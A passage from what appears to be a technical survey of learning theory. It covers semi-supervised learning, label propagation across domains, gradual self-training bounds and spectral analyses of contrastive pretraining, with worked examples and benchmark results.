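When n points are spread over a d-dimensional unit cube, neighboring points are roughly n^(−1/d) apart. In two dimensions, 100 labeled inputs are about 0.1 apart and 10,000 unlabeled ones about 0.01 apart. If the gap is 0.3 wide, the labeled inputs are enough to reveal it, and the unlabeled ones are unnecessary. If it is 0.03 wide, only the unlabeled inputs are dense enough to reveal it, and they can help a great deal. If it is 0.003 wide, neither set is dense enough. According to the restatement in *Generalization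 Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (2019), if the gap is wider than a constant times ((log m)²/m)^(1/d), some semi-supervised student can do as well as one that is given the regions in advance.

### Three negative results

These positive theorems all assume a link between the inputs and the labels. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) dropped this assumption. They proved that, for some basic types of classifier on a line, knowing a smooth input distribution completely reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two. They conjectured that something similar holds for every type of classifier and every distribution.

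The simplest such classifier is a threshold, with label 0 below it and label 1 above. After n labels, the threshold must lie between the highest input labeled 0 and the lowest input labeled 1, an interval that holds about 2/n of all inputs on average. Unlabeled inputs show how inputs are distributed within this interval, so the student can choose a threshold that leaves half of the interval's inputs on each side. But unlabeled inputs do not show where in the interval the true threshold is if every position is possible whatever the distribution.

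So knowing the input distribution alone cannot greatly reduce the number of labels needed, at least in the cases they proved. This does not contradict Rigollet, whose assumption excludes any labeling that splits a cluster.

Ben-David and colleagues also warn that common methods may need more than a link between inputs and labels, and can mislead even if each class has a distribution with a single peak. For example, suppose two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions of the same width, with centers 1.5 standard deviations apart. Together they form a single peak, and the best boundary passes through its highest point. A method that places the boundary where density is low would move it away from this point, toward putting everything in one class. Putting everything in one class would raise the error from about 23% to 50%.

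In *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression*, Lafferty and Wasserman (2007) compared *minimax rates*, meaning how fast the error falls with more data on the hardest problem in a class. They found that some common methods that use a graph penalty had no faster rate than methods that use only labeled inputs. It may help explain this that ordinary nearest-neighbor methods already adapt to a manifold. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux point out that they do so because straight-line distances between very close points nearly equal distances along the surface. Given enough labels, the student may get the benefit of the low dimension without any unlabeled inputs.

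The result doesn't rule out improvements on particular problems or with few labels, and it doesn't apply to every method that uses unlabeled inputs. Lafferty and Wasserman developed other such methods that provably improve on supervised learning. *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning* (Niyogi, 2013) describes a class of problems in which no supervised student can learn effectively, while a student that knows the manifold, or learns it from unlabeled inputs, needs relatively few labels.

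*Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, 2009) showed that in two or more dimensions, the standard graph method's solution becomes uninformative as a student with a fixed number of labels receives more and more unlabeled inputs. The solution becomes almost constant, with narrow spikes at the labeled points.

The chain of five points does not show this, because a chain has only one dimension. However many equally linked points lie between its ends, the values fall evenly from 1 to 0. A cone-shaped spike of height 1 and radius r around a labeled point shows what changes in higher dimensions. Its slope is 1/r, and the penalty is roughly the squared slope times the spike's volume. In d dimensions the volume is proportional to rᵈ, so the penalty is proportional to r^(d−2). Narrowing the spike therefore raises the penalty in one dimension but shrinks it toward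 zero in three, where the student can match the labels with almost no penalty while its predictions elsewhere ignore them. In two dimensions, narrowing a cone leaves the penalty unchanged, but a more sharply pointed spike can bring it toward zero. Random walks show the same effect. In a large cloud of points, a random walk usually takes so long to reach a labeled point that its starting point hardly affects which one it reaches.

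This shows that a few labels and unlimited unlabeled inputs are not always enough for this method. The method may still work when the number of labels grows too. And if two clusters have no links between them and each contains labels of only one class, the method gives every point in a cluster that cluster's label, however many unlabeled points there are. Nadler and colleagues contrast the method with one that fits the labels using only a few of the smoothest functions on the graph. That approach largely excludes narrow spikes because they are not smooth.

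*A Simple Algorithm for Semi-supervised Learning with Improved Generalization Error Bound* (2012) interprets the results of Lafferty and Wasserman and of Nadler and colleagues as evidence that the manifold assumption alone is not enough to improve on supervised guarantees. Similarly, in coverage expansion, whether labels reach T depends partly on how the student uses the graph, even when the graph links mostly inputs of the same class.

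### The cost of high dimensions

Methods that look for gaps or surfaces in a sample all need a dense sample. By the spacing estimate above, revealing a gap 0.1 wide takes on the order of 100 inputs in two dimensions, but 10 billion in ten. Rigollet's bound also requires many more inputs as the dimension grows. With a standard density estimator and a moderately smooth density, the error from finding the clusters shrinks roughly like m^(−2/(4+d)). Halving this error requires about six times as many unlabeled inputs in one dimension and about 4,000 times as many in twenty.

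As the number of dimensions grows, an input's nearest neighbors also get farther away. If inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube evenly, a smaller cube containing 1% of them has sides 63% as long as the full cube's, so a graph that links each input to its nearest 1% may link inputs that have little in common. Bengio and colleagues give a rule for how many examples a standard averaging method needs. If the method reaches some error with 100 examples in one dimension, it needs on the order of 100^((4+d)/5) to reach the same error in d dimensions, or about 400,000 in ten.

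If the inputs lie exactly on a manifold, the problem is smaller because only the manifold's own dimension matters. A low dimension is plausible for printed digits, but Bengio and colleagues expect tens or hundreds of dimensions for language or complex scenes. Strong curvature makes the problem harder, because a straight-line neighborhood follows the manifold only over short distances.

Bengio and colleagues prove that label propagation never produces more separate regions of constant label than there are labeled inputs. If the true labels alternate like a checkerboard with three squares along each of ten dimensions, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, regions. A person could describe this pattern in one sentence, but label propagation needs a label in every square because it relies only on local links. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for methods that learn similarity from distant examples as well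 as nearby ones.

The sample needed to build a graph grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface the inputs lie on, and no realistic sample of images or text is large enough. Later theories avoid this requirement by assuming expansion in the whole population of inputs rather than in a sample, or by linking inputs that share an augmented copy, such as the same crop of a photograph.

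## Labels carried across groups and gradual shifts, 2020 to 2022

Suppose a teacher labels photographs of poodles as dogs but abstains on every photograph of a Labrador. *Domain adaptation* is the study of how to move a model from a labeled source population to an unlabeled target population, including cases like this one, where the two share no inputs. It is the classical setting closest to a teacher that abstains.

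### One class in two groups

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, divide S and T into pieces and pair each piece of S with a piece of T that has the same true label. For example, poodles eating dog food might form a pair with Labradors eating meat. The student doesn't need to know the pairs. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- On each piece of S, the teacher gives the correct label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ. On T, it may be wrong everywhere.
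- No piece of T is more than r times as common within T as its partner is within S. If motorcycles make up 50% of the vehicles in S and 90% of those in T, their ratio is 1.8.
- Slightly altered copies of an input nearly always share its true label. This fails for at most a share μ of inputs, with S and T weighted equally.
- Within each pair, any set that makes up at most half of the pair has neighbors whose share is at least c times its own, with c above 1. Two inputs are neighbors if they have an altered copy in common.

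The assumption that altered copies share a true label is called *separation*, and μ is the separation error. The assumption about neighbors is a form of *expansion*. As in co-training, it rules out groups of inputs that are cut off from the rest. Cai and colleagues take it from Wei and colleagues (2020), who required it across a whole class and not just within each pair.

The student considers only classifiers that are inconsistent on at most a share μ of inputs, meaning that they give an input and one of its altered copies different labels. Among these, it picks the one that disagrees least with the teacher on S. Its error then satisfies

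error on T ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ.

To see why, suppose the student splits a pair between two labels. Take the set of inputs that get the rarer label and whose altered copies all get it too. By expansion, this set has neighbors outside itself. Each neighbor shares an altered copy with an input in the set, so that copy has the rarer label. The neighbor must therefore be inconsistent, since otherwise it would belong to the set. Inconsistent inputs make up at most μ of all inputs, so the set's share is at most μ/(c − 1) if c is at most 2. With μ = 0.1% and c = 1.5, that is 0.2% of inputs. The student therefore gives nearly all inputs in almost every pair the same label, and fitting the teacher on S makes that label correct for most pairs.

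Suppose there are two classes and the teacher mislabels 10% of every piece of S, so γ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Let r = 1 and c = 1.5. If μ is 0.1%, the bound is 5%. If μ is 1%, the bound is 50%, which is no better than guessing. The teacher's accuracy affects the bound only through γ. A teacher that is right 55% of the time has γ = 0.1, which raises the bound at μ = 0.1% from 5% to 40%. If μ is zero, the bound is zero for any positive γ.

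If a piece of T has no partner in S, no finite r exists and the theorem gives no guarantee. A student may still label inputs in that piece correctly, but this theory can't explain why.

A version of the theorem covers neural networks trained on finite samples, and the number of inputs it requires does not grow exponentially with the input dimension. Exponential growth was the main obstacle for older methods that looked for clusters in a sample.

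Cai and colleagues tested *consistency training*, which trains a student to give altered copies of an input the same label. They used ENTITY-30, an image benchmark in which S and T contain different subclasses of the same 30 classes. Every model started from a network trained without labels to group similar images and place altered copies of an image close together. Fine-tuning on S alone gave 91.9% accuracy on S and 56.7% on T. FixMatch, which trains a model to give strongly altered copies of an image the same label as weakly altered ones, reached 72.6% on T. Two methods that make the features of S and T statistically alike reached 61% and 64% on T.

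The gain of 16 points agrees with the theory, but the experiment doesn't test the theory's assumptions, and 27% of the answers on T were still wrong. On two older benchmarks, where S and T differ mainly in style, for example between artistic images and photographs, adding FixMatch to the better of the two feature-matching methods raised average accuracy by only 0.7 and 1.6 points.

The theorem extends to cases where a piece of S and its partner in T share no neighbors, provided a larger unlabeled dataset contains both and connects them through other inputs. The factor 8 in the bound becomes 4κ, where κ is an upper limit on the ratio of an input's probability within its piece to its probability within the larger group. If each piece makes up an evenly spread tenth of its group, κ is 10, and the 5% bound becomes 25%.

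### Relabeling a chain of datasets

In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) also use intermediate inputs, but in a known order. One of their tasks is to predict gender from American high school portraits. The earliest 2,000 photographs, from 1905 to 1935, have labels. The next 14,000 have none, and the target is the 2,000 after those, from 1969 to 1973. Hairstyles, clothes and photography change over the decades, but only slightly from one year to the next.

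*Gradual self-training* starts with a model trained on the labeled dataset. That model labels the next dataset in the chain, and a new model trains on those pseudolabels. The process repeats with each new model until it reaches the target dataset. In the experiments, each round discarded the 10% of images on which the model was least confident.

Kumar and colleagues compared this procedure with three alternatives on the portraits and on handwritten digits. They rotated the labeled digits by 0 to 5 degrees, the target digits by 55 to 60 degrees, and the rest by angles in between. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the model could not track an image across angles.

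| Accuracy on the target (%) | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, unchanged | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training directly on the target | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data at once | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 83.8 |

On the digits, most of the gain comes from the order of the data, since pooling the same images raises accuracy by only six points. The gain on the portraits is smaller, and the comparison with the direct jump is less fair because the jump used fewer unlabeled images. The source models were 97% to 98% accurate on new source images, so the chain still loses about 14 points on the portraits.

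Each step works if the model leaves a wide margin between its boundary and the data. Inputs that then shift by less than this margin stay on the correct side of the old boundary, and retraining restores the margin. The margin depends on regularization (here dropout and batch normalization). In a separate comparison, turning regularization off during self-training lowered accuracy on the digits from 83.8% to 45.8%. With more data (20,000 images at each angle), accuracy was still only 55.1% without regularization, compared with 87.4% with it.

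### How the guaranteed error grows

Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers linear classifiers. It measures a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and between 0 and 1 for a correct one, depending on how close the input is to the boundary. A limit R on the size of the weights sets the margin at 1/R. The theorem assumes that the share of each class stays the same, that some classifier has low loss on every dataset, and that each class can be matched with itself in the next dataset by moving inputs a distance of at most ρ, which is below 1/R. With unlimited unlabeled data, the loss after k steps is at most

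(2/(1 − ρR))^(k+1) × initial loss.

If the inputs move by half the margin at each step, the factor is 4. An initial loss of 0.1% then gives a bound of 1.6% after one step, 6.4% after two, 25.6% after three and more than 100% after four. Even with smaller steps, the bound at least doubles each time, because the factor never falls below 2. In one experiment, networks adapted to digits rotated in 20 steps of 3 degrees and still had 93% accuracy. For a linear classifier, the bound over 20 steps would be at least two million times the initial loss.

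The bound is pessimistic for the digits, but the loss can grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct chains that satisfy every assumption and on which the loss doubles every two steps. An initial loss of 0.1% reaches at least 50% after 20 steps, even with unlimited data. Under the same assumptions, though, a direct jump of only two steps can take a source model from perfect on the first dataset to wrong on every input in the third.

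Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, derived a bound that adds an amount at each step instead of multiplying. For classifiers and losses that vary smoothly, the target loss is at most

initial loss + O(kΔ + k/√n) + Õ(1/√(nk)).

Here Δ is the average distance between consecutive datasets, labels included, and n is the number of unlabeled inputs in each. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. The main step in the proof is to show that applying a smooth classifier to a nearby dataset changes its loss by at most a constant times the distance between the datasets, however large the loss already was.

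Three simple rules show how much the form of the bound matters. All start from 1% error.

| Steps | Error doubles (%) | Error grows by 1 point (%) | Two-thirds of the error remains, plus 1 point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | over 100 | 8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | over 100 | 11 | 3.0 |

Splitting every step in half leaves the path length kΔ unchanged, so the additive bound gets worse only because the model is retrained more often. Under the multiplicative bound, a single factor of 4 becomes two factors of 2.67, which multiply to 7.1. The experimental results look more like the additive bound. On four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the target error first fell and then rose as they increased the number of steps.

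But the additive bound doesn't explain why moving from source to target through a chain of small shifts works better than moving there directly. The argument about smooth classifiers also applies to the source model without retraining. Its loss on the target rises by at most a constant times the direct distance between source and target, and He, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gradual Domain Adaptation* that no chain is shorter than that distance. The unchanged source model therefore has a guarantee of the same form, without the retraining terms, yet it labeled only 32% of the rotated digits correctly.

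The two analyses also seem to conflict. With no shift and unlimited data, the additive bound allows no increase in loss, but Kumar and colleagues give a case where one round of self-training doubles it under those conditions. This is probably because Kumar and colleagues round the old model's outputs to definite labels before retraining, a step that Wang and colleagues treat as a small modification to the loss.

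The last column of the table comes from a later refinement, *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024). The method trains each model against the worst dataset within some distance of the current one, considering only datasets from a known family. If the worst-case loss rises steeply with distance, the error bound can still grow exponentially. If it rises slowly enough, each step retains at most two-thirds of the previous error and adds a fixed amount, so the bound levels off at three times that amount. On digits rotated in four steps of 15 degrees, the method was 8 points more accurate at the end than gradual self-training. The bounded guarantee depends on knowing the family. Saberi and colleagues show that without this restriction, errors can accumulate again, even for two bell-shaped classes. *Transfer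 learning via interpolating structures* (2026) still lists accumulated shift and the spread of pseudolabel errors as important factors in gradual self-training.

### Broken links

A chain of intermediate inputs can replace direct overlap between S and T, but only if the labels stay correct at every step. Kumar and colleagues tested a chain of digit datasets that changed gradually in composition but skipped the intermediate angles. Each dataset mixed upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, and the share of rotated digits rose by 5 percentage points per step. Accuracy on the target was 33.5%, compared with 33.0% when going directly to the target. The rotated digits had no close neighbors among the upright ones at any point in the chain, so the model mislabeled them when they first appeared and then trained on its mistakes.

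A break can also be undetectable from the unlabeled data. Suppose positive inputs form a cluster at 0 degrees on a circle and negative ones form an equally large cluster at 180 degrees. The old boundary still labels both clusters correctly if they rotate by 60 degrees, but if they rotate by 120 degrees, the positive cluster is closer to the old negative position and the model swaps the two labels. Retraining on these labels gives a wide margin, confident predictions and 100% error, and every small step afterwards preserves the swap. The mistake can't be detected from the unlabeled inputs because a rotation of 60 degrees in the other direction would have produced the same two clusters, and the model's labels would then have been correct. The theorems exclude such cases by assuming that each shift is small compared with the distance between the classes.

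That assumption is hard to check because it concerns labeled distances, and He and colleagues note that Δ can't be measured directly when the intermediate datasets have no labels. They instead assume that some set of features has the same relation to the label in every dataset, and they generate missing intermediate datasets by matching source inputs with target inputs and blending their features. If the matching pairs a source cat with a target dog, the blended inputs form a smooth path that carries the wrong label. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) likewise assumes that the datasets lie in order along a gradual path, and uses target labels only to evaluate the result. One true label from a later dataset would expose the swap on the circle, as in the color-and-shape example. But in a chain that runs from easy tasks to hard ones, there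 may be nobody who can supply that label.

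## Augmentation graphs and spectral connectivity, 2021 to 2022

Self-training spreads labels once some inputs have them, but pretraining can determine much of where they will spread before any exist. Cai and colleagues, for example, started from a pretrained network on ENTITY-30. In *contrastive pretraining*, a network maps each input to a list of numbers, its *features*. The network is trained without labels to make the features of two altered copies of one image similar and those of copies of different images dissimilar. A simple classifier then learns from the features of the labeled inputs. If all the labels come from S, the classifier's answers on T depend on the features that pretraining gave the inputs in T.

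### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe this process with an *augmentation graph*. Its nodes are all the augmented inputs, meaning every crop, blurred copy and recolored copy of every image that could occur. The weight of the link between x and x′ is the chance of getting that pair by drawing an original image z at random and altering it twice:

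w(x, x′) = average over z of P(x | z) × P(x′ | z).

A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog are barely linked, because hardly any photograph could produce both. Photographs of two very different French bulldogs may have no direct link either, but a chain of other bulldog photographs can connect them if each photograph could produce an augmented copy that the next could also produce.

The graph covers the whole population of images. Two images in a training sample almost never share an augmented copy, so a graph built from the sample, as in older neighbor-graph methods, would have almost no edges. HaoChen and colleagues build neither graph. They train a network on a sample and prove that its loss on the population is close to its loss on the sample. The number of images needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the complexity of the network.

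### Slow patterns on a graph

If every node has a number, an averaging step replaces each number with the weighted average of the numbers at that node and the nodes it links to. Most patterns of numbers change shape in this step. An *eigenvector* is a pattern that keeps its shape and only shrinks by a fixed factor, its *eigenvalue*.

A pattern with the same number everywhere does not shrink, so its eigenvalue is 1. If the graph consists of two unconnected clusters, a pattern of 1 on one cluster and 0 on the other does not shrink either. A pattern that changes sign across many strong links shrinks quickly, because averaging mixes positive and negative numbers. The top eigenvectors, those with the largest eigenvalues, therefore change most slowly along the links and show which nodes belong together.

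The *spectral contrastive loss* trains a network f, which gives each input k features, to find these patterns:

loss = −2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))².

Here x and x⁺ are copies of the same image, while x and x⁻ are copies of two images drawn independently. The dot product f(x)·f(x′) multiplies matching features and adds the results. The first term rewards a large f(x)·f(x⁺), and the second penalizes any f(x)·f(x⁻) far from zero.

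To see what minimizes the loss, take one pair of nodes with link weight w and frequencies P(x) and P(x′), and write t for their dot product. The pair contributes −2wt + P(x)P(x′)t², which is lowest at

t = w / (P(x)P(x′)).

This ratio is how many times more often the pair comes from a single original than it would by chance. If a pair is three times as common as it would be by chance, its ideal dot product is 3. Apart from a constant, the loss is a weighted squared error between the network's dot products and these ratios. With only k features per input, the network usually cannot match every ratio. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem on matrix approximation shows that the best approximation uses the top k eigenvectors. The learned features may be rescaled or mixed versions of these eigenvectors, but this doesn't change what a linear classifier can do with them.

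In practice, the loss also performs about as well as established methods. A linear classifier on features learned with it reached 92.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, compared with 90.6% and 91.4% for two established contrastive methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. On ImageNet it reached 67.0%, compared with 66.5% to 68.1% for four established methods.

### How much error the graph allows

HaoChen and colleagues bound the error of the best linear classifier on these features with two properties of the graph. Let q be the lowest possible error rate for guessing an original's class from one altered copy. It is small if few links cross between classes. Let h measure how hard the graph is to cut: however someone divides the nodes into k/2 groups, at least one group has a share h or more of its link weight leading out of it. If the graph has m clusters and k is more than 2m, any such division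 must split a cluster, so h reflects how well connected the clusters are inside. Then

error ≤ Õ(q/h²),

where Õ omits a constant and a logarithmic factor. If q is 0.01% and h is 10%, the ratio is 1%. If h is only 1%, the ratio is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing.

The proof treats the true labels as another pattern on the graph. Few links cross between classes, so this pattern changes slowly. The eigenvectors outside the top k all change quickly, at a rate of at least roughly h². If they made up a large part of the label pattern, it would change quickly too, so they make up at most about q/h² of it. A linear classifier can reproduce the rest of the pattern from the k features.

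A theory that requires expansion across a whole class can't allow the class to consist of several unconnected clusters, such as one for each breed of dog, but the spectral theory can. But its classifier is trained on labels from the whole population. If the teacher skips every Labrador, the features may still separate Labradors from everything else. Whether the classifier labels them as dogs then depends on the links between clusters, which are much weaker than those within them.

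### Two classes in two domains

In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) study these links in a graph with four nodes: clock sketches, butterfly sketches, clock photographs and butterfly photographs. The labeled sketches form S and the unlabeled photographs form T, and pretraining uses both. Altering an image can move it between nodes. Removing color makes a photograph look more like a sketch, and a crop that keeps only 8% of an image may not show whether the object is a clock or a butterfly.

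Suppose all four nodes are equally common. The table shows each link's share of a node's total weight in two possible graphs.

| Link from a node to | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Same domain, other class | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Same class, other domain | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Other class, other domain | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both graphs have the same four eigenvectors, but two of the eigenvalues differ.

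| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue in A | Eigenvalue in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Domain | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For example, averaging the class pattern in graph A changes the value for clock sketches from 1 to 0.60 + 0.15 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.5. The other three values also halve.

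Pretraining with three features keeps the three patterns with the largest eigenvalues, which in graph A are the constant, domain and class patterns. The two kinds of sketch differ only in the class pattern, so the linear classifier that separates them with the widest margin uses only that pattern. Clock photographs have the same value in the class pattern as clock sketches, so the classifier labels every photograph correctly.

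In graph B, pretraining drops the class pattern and keeps the mixed one. The classifier still labels every sketch correctly, but it mislabels every photograph because the mixed pattern has the same value for clock photographs as for butterfly sketches. A fourth feature would not help, because the mixed pattern would still outweigh the class pattern.

As with the two rotating clusters on the circle, nothing in the unlabeled data distinguishes graph A from graph B, because swapping the names "clock photo" and "butterfly photo" turns one graph into the other. An assumption about true labels rules out graph B, namely that altering an image is less likely to change both its class and its domain than to change just one of them.

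Shen and colleagues prove a version for any number of classes r, using r + 1 features and a random graph with n inputs in each combination of class and domain. They assume that links within a combination are the most likely and links that change both class and domain are the least likely. The error on the target domain then shrinks as n grows. The bound also depends on how much more likely links that change only class or only domain are than links that change both. If this gap becomes ten times smaller, the bound requires at least a hundred times as many inputs.

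The source and target features don't have to look alike. In graph A, the domain pattern perfectly separates sketches from photographs, but this does no harm because the classifier does not use it. Older domain adaptation methods try to remove such differences. Shen and colleagues construct a case in which altering a labeled input can never produce certain target inputs. A method that matches the features of the two domains can then satisfy its training objective and still misclassify a third of the target inputs. Contrastive pretraining leads to no errors in this case because it also uses links between unlabeled inputs.

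### Measuring the links

Shen and colleagues tested the approach on four image benchmarks. They pretrained a network on unlabeled images from both domains and fine-tuned it with labels from one. They compared this with training on the labeled domain alone, with DANN, which matches features, and with SENTRY, a self-training method.

| Accuracy on the target (%) | Labeled domain alone | Best of DANN and SENTRY | Contrastive pretraining |
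|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (average of 12 pairs) | 37.7 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |

Pretraining roughly tied with the best alternative on two benchmarks and beat it on the other two. Adding unlabeled images from related domains raised its accuracy by another 4 to 7 points on the three benchmarks where Shen and colleagues tried this. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other styles, a classifier using the pretrained features could tell two domains apart with 8% error, compared with 14% using DANN's features. Pretraining therefore let a classifier trained on one domain's labels work on another domain, even though the features still distinguished the two.

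Link strengths were estimated by training classifiers to tell apart altered images from two groups. A higher error suggests that the groups' altered images overlap more.

| Error in telling two groups apart (%) | Same class, other domain | Same domain, other class | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, classifier trained from scratch | 36.6 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| DomainNet, classifier trained from scratch | 27.4 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
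| DomainNet, fine-tuned from the pretrained network CLIP | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

In every row, groups that differ in both respects are the easiest to tell apart, as the theory requires, though sometimes only by a small margin. The absolute numbers depend heavily on the classifier, and one trained from scratch on few images probably overstates the overlap.

A formula with two fitted exponents, using only the ratios between these estimates, explained 78% of the variation in accuracy gains across the 12 pairs of DomainNet domains. It explained an average of only 21% for the comparison methods. Twelve pairs is a small sample, so an experiment that changed the links is more convincing. On Living-17, Shen and colleagues pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognize, which removed the images most likely to connect the two domains. Accuracy on the target domain was 4 to 16 points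 lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

All these measurements require the true classes of target images, which are missing for tasks that no one can label.

### When a weak preference is enough

The four-node example is unusually symmetric. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for general graphs under a weaker condition. A target input needs stronger links to its own class in the source domain than to the other classes there, but the comparison no longer involves links between classes within a domain.

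The reason is simplest when there are enough features for the dot products to match the link weights exactly. Take a classifier that averages the features of each source class and assigns a new input to the class whose average has the larger dot product with it. Its score for a clock photograph is then proportional to

(link weight to clock sketches) − (link weight to butterfly sketches).

In graph A this is 0.15 − 0.05, or 0.10, and the answer is "clock". In graph B it is −0.10, and the answer is "butterfly".

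HaoChen and colleagues point out that the theory of Cai and colleagues requires links within a class across domains to be stronger than links between classes within a domain. The theory therefore can't explain transfer in both directions. Given photographs and sketches of dogs and cats, a classifier can learn dog versus cat from photographs and apply it to sketches, or learn photograph versus sketch from dogs and apply it to cats. Under the theory, the first case would require dog photographs to have stronger links to dog sketches than to cat photographs, and the second would require the opposite. The weaker condition allows both because it only requires each of these links to be stronger than the link from dog photographs to cat sketches.

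With fewer features, the dot products only roughly match the links, and the proof requires more than each target input having more link weight to its own class in the source than to any other. In one version, the link weight to its own class must be at least about eight times the weight to any other source class. It must also be at least about eight times the square of the largest share of link weight that any input has outside its own cluster. If that share is 5%, a target input needs about 2% of its link weight to go to its own class in the source, and an input with exactly 2% can have at most about 0.25% going to any other source class. Graph A has a ratio of only 3, so it would fail this test, although its classifier makes no mistakes.

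The classifier in this theorem also gives more weight to directions in which the features vary a lot. This corresponds to taking a t-step random walk from a target input and asking which source class it is more likely to reach. A few steps reduce the noise, but too many would erase the small preference for the right class. HaoChen and colleagues compared this classifier with an ordinary linear one trained by logistic regression on the same pretrained features.

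| Accuracy on the target (%) | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Class averages (t = 1) | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| Class averages, reweighted (t = 2) | 72.0 | 65.1 |

Plain class averages were less accurate than the ordinary classifier on the source domain S, but 13 to 16 points more accurate on the target domain T. The features already contained the information needed to carry labels from S to T, and the ordinary classifier made less use of it despite fitting S better. A student's accuracy on S is therefore a poor guide to choosing between ways of using the same features on T.

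### Do copies of different images overlap?

These theorems require altered copies of different images to coincide sometimes, since otherwise no links connect the images. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue that such copies may almost never coincide in practice. They trained a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of one class an altered copy came from, and it was right on more than 99.5% of new copies.

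They calculate that an identification error of 0.5% across the population would leave the graph so loosely connected that the 2021 bound would multiply any excess in a network's loss above the minimum by a factor on the order of 10,000 or more. The test is not conclusive, though. It covers only 5,000 images, while the theory of HaoChen and colleagues relies on the far larger number of images that could occur. HaoChen and colleagues had already said that images in a sample hardly ever share copies.

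Saunshi and colleagues also show that if altered copies of different images never overlap, the loss depends only on which copies come from the same original. Randomly exchanging the features of whole images, so that all copies of a cat get the features that copies of some truck had, then scrambles the classes without changing the loss, because copies of one image still match and copies of different images still differ. When there are far fewer features than images, some network with the lowest possible loss leaves a linear classifier with close to 50% error on a balanced two-class task. A guarantee based only on the loss and the altered copies therefore cannot promise a lower error.

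A small example has this problem. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the label depends on the first few. Altering an input shrinks the last few numbers by a random factor but keeps their signs, so the original is always recoverable.

| Network that produces the features | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best case, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100 |
| Worst case, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50 |
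| Neural network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Neural network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The linear network has the highest loss and nearly perfect accuracy. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, raises the neural network's accuracy by 15 points while leaving its loss almost unchanged.

Saunshi and colleagues found a similar result on real images when they eliminated the overlap between altered copies of different images. They did this by adding a few pixels that identified each CIFAR-10 image and remained after every alteration. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer used these pixels to reach a very low loss, but their features were nearly useless for classification. A convolutional network (ResNet-18) did not use the pixels and had a higher loss, but still classified well. So contrastive pretraining can succeed without any overlap, and the architecture can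 determine whether it does. With the standard alterations and no added pixels, all three architectures performed about equally well.

Saunshi and colleagues also found differences between models on text, using news articles from four topics. A model that used only word counts reached about 90% accuracy no matter how they altered the articles. For a transformer, and for a recurrent network under some of the alterations, a lower loss didn't reliably bring higher accuracy.

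### Clusters that the architecture can separate

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, accept the objection and add the architecture to the theory. A graph may have very many unconnected clusters, but only those the network can separate matter. If the network cannot give two groups clearly different features, they act as one cluster even if no link joins them.

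Their bound resembles the 2021 one. Suppose there are m equally common clusters that the network can tell apart but cannot split further, and each has a single label. If pairs of copies fall in different clusters with probability at most p, and b measures how well connected each cluster is against any split that the network can make, then a linear classifier on m features has a mean squared error of at most

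(p/b) × 1/(1 − mp).

With ten clusters, p = 0.1% and b = 0.1, this is about 1%. If the network could compute any function, b would be zero whenever a cluster contained two unconnected parts, and there would be no guarantee.

Limiting which functions a network can compute can greatly reduce the number of features it needs. In a similar example, each input has 30 numbers, alterations leave five of them unchanged, and the label is the sign of one of those five. A linear network needs only five features to support a perfect classifier. If the network can compute any function, even with 2²⁹ (about 537 million) features, some network with the lowest possible loss is no more useful than one that always predicts zero. A network with a single ReLU layer needs 32 features and can handle any labeling that depends on the five unchanged numbers.

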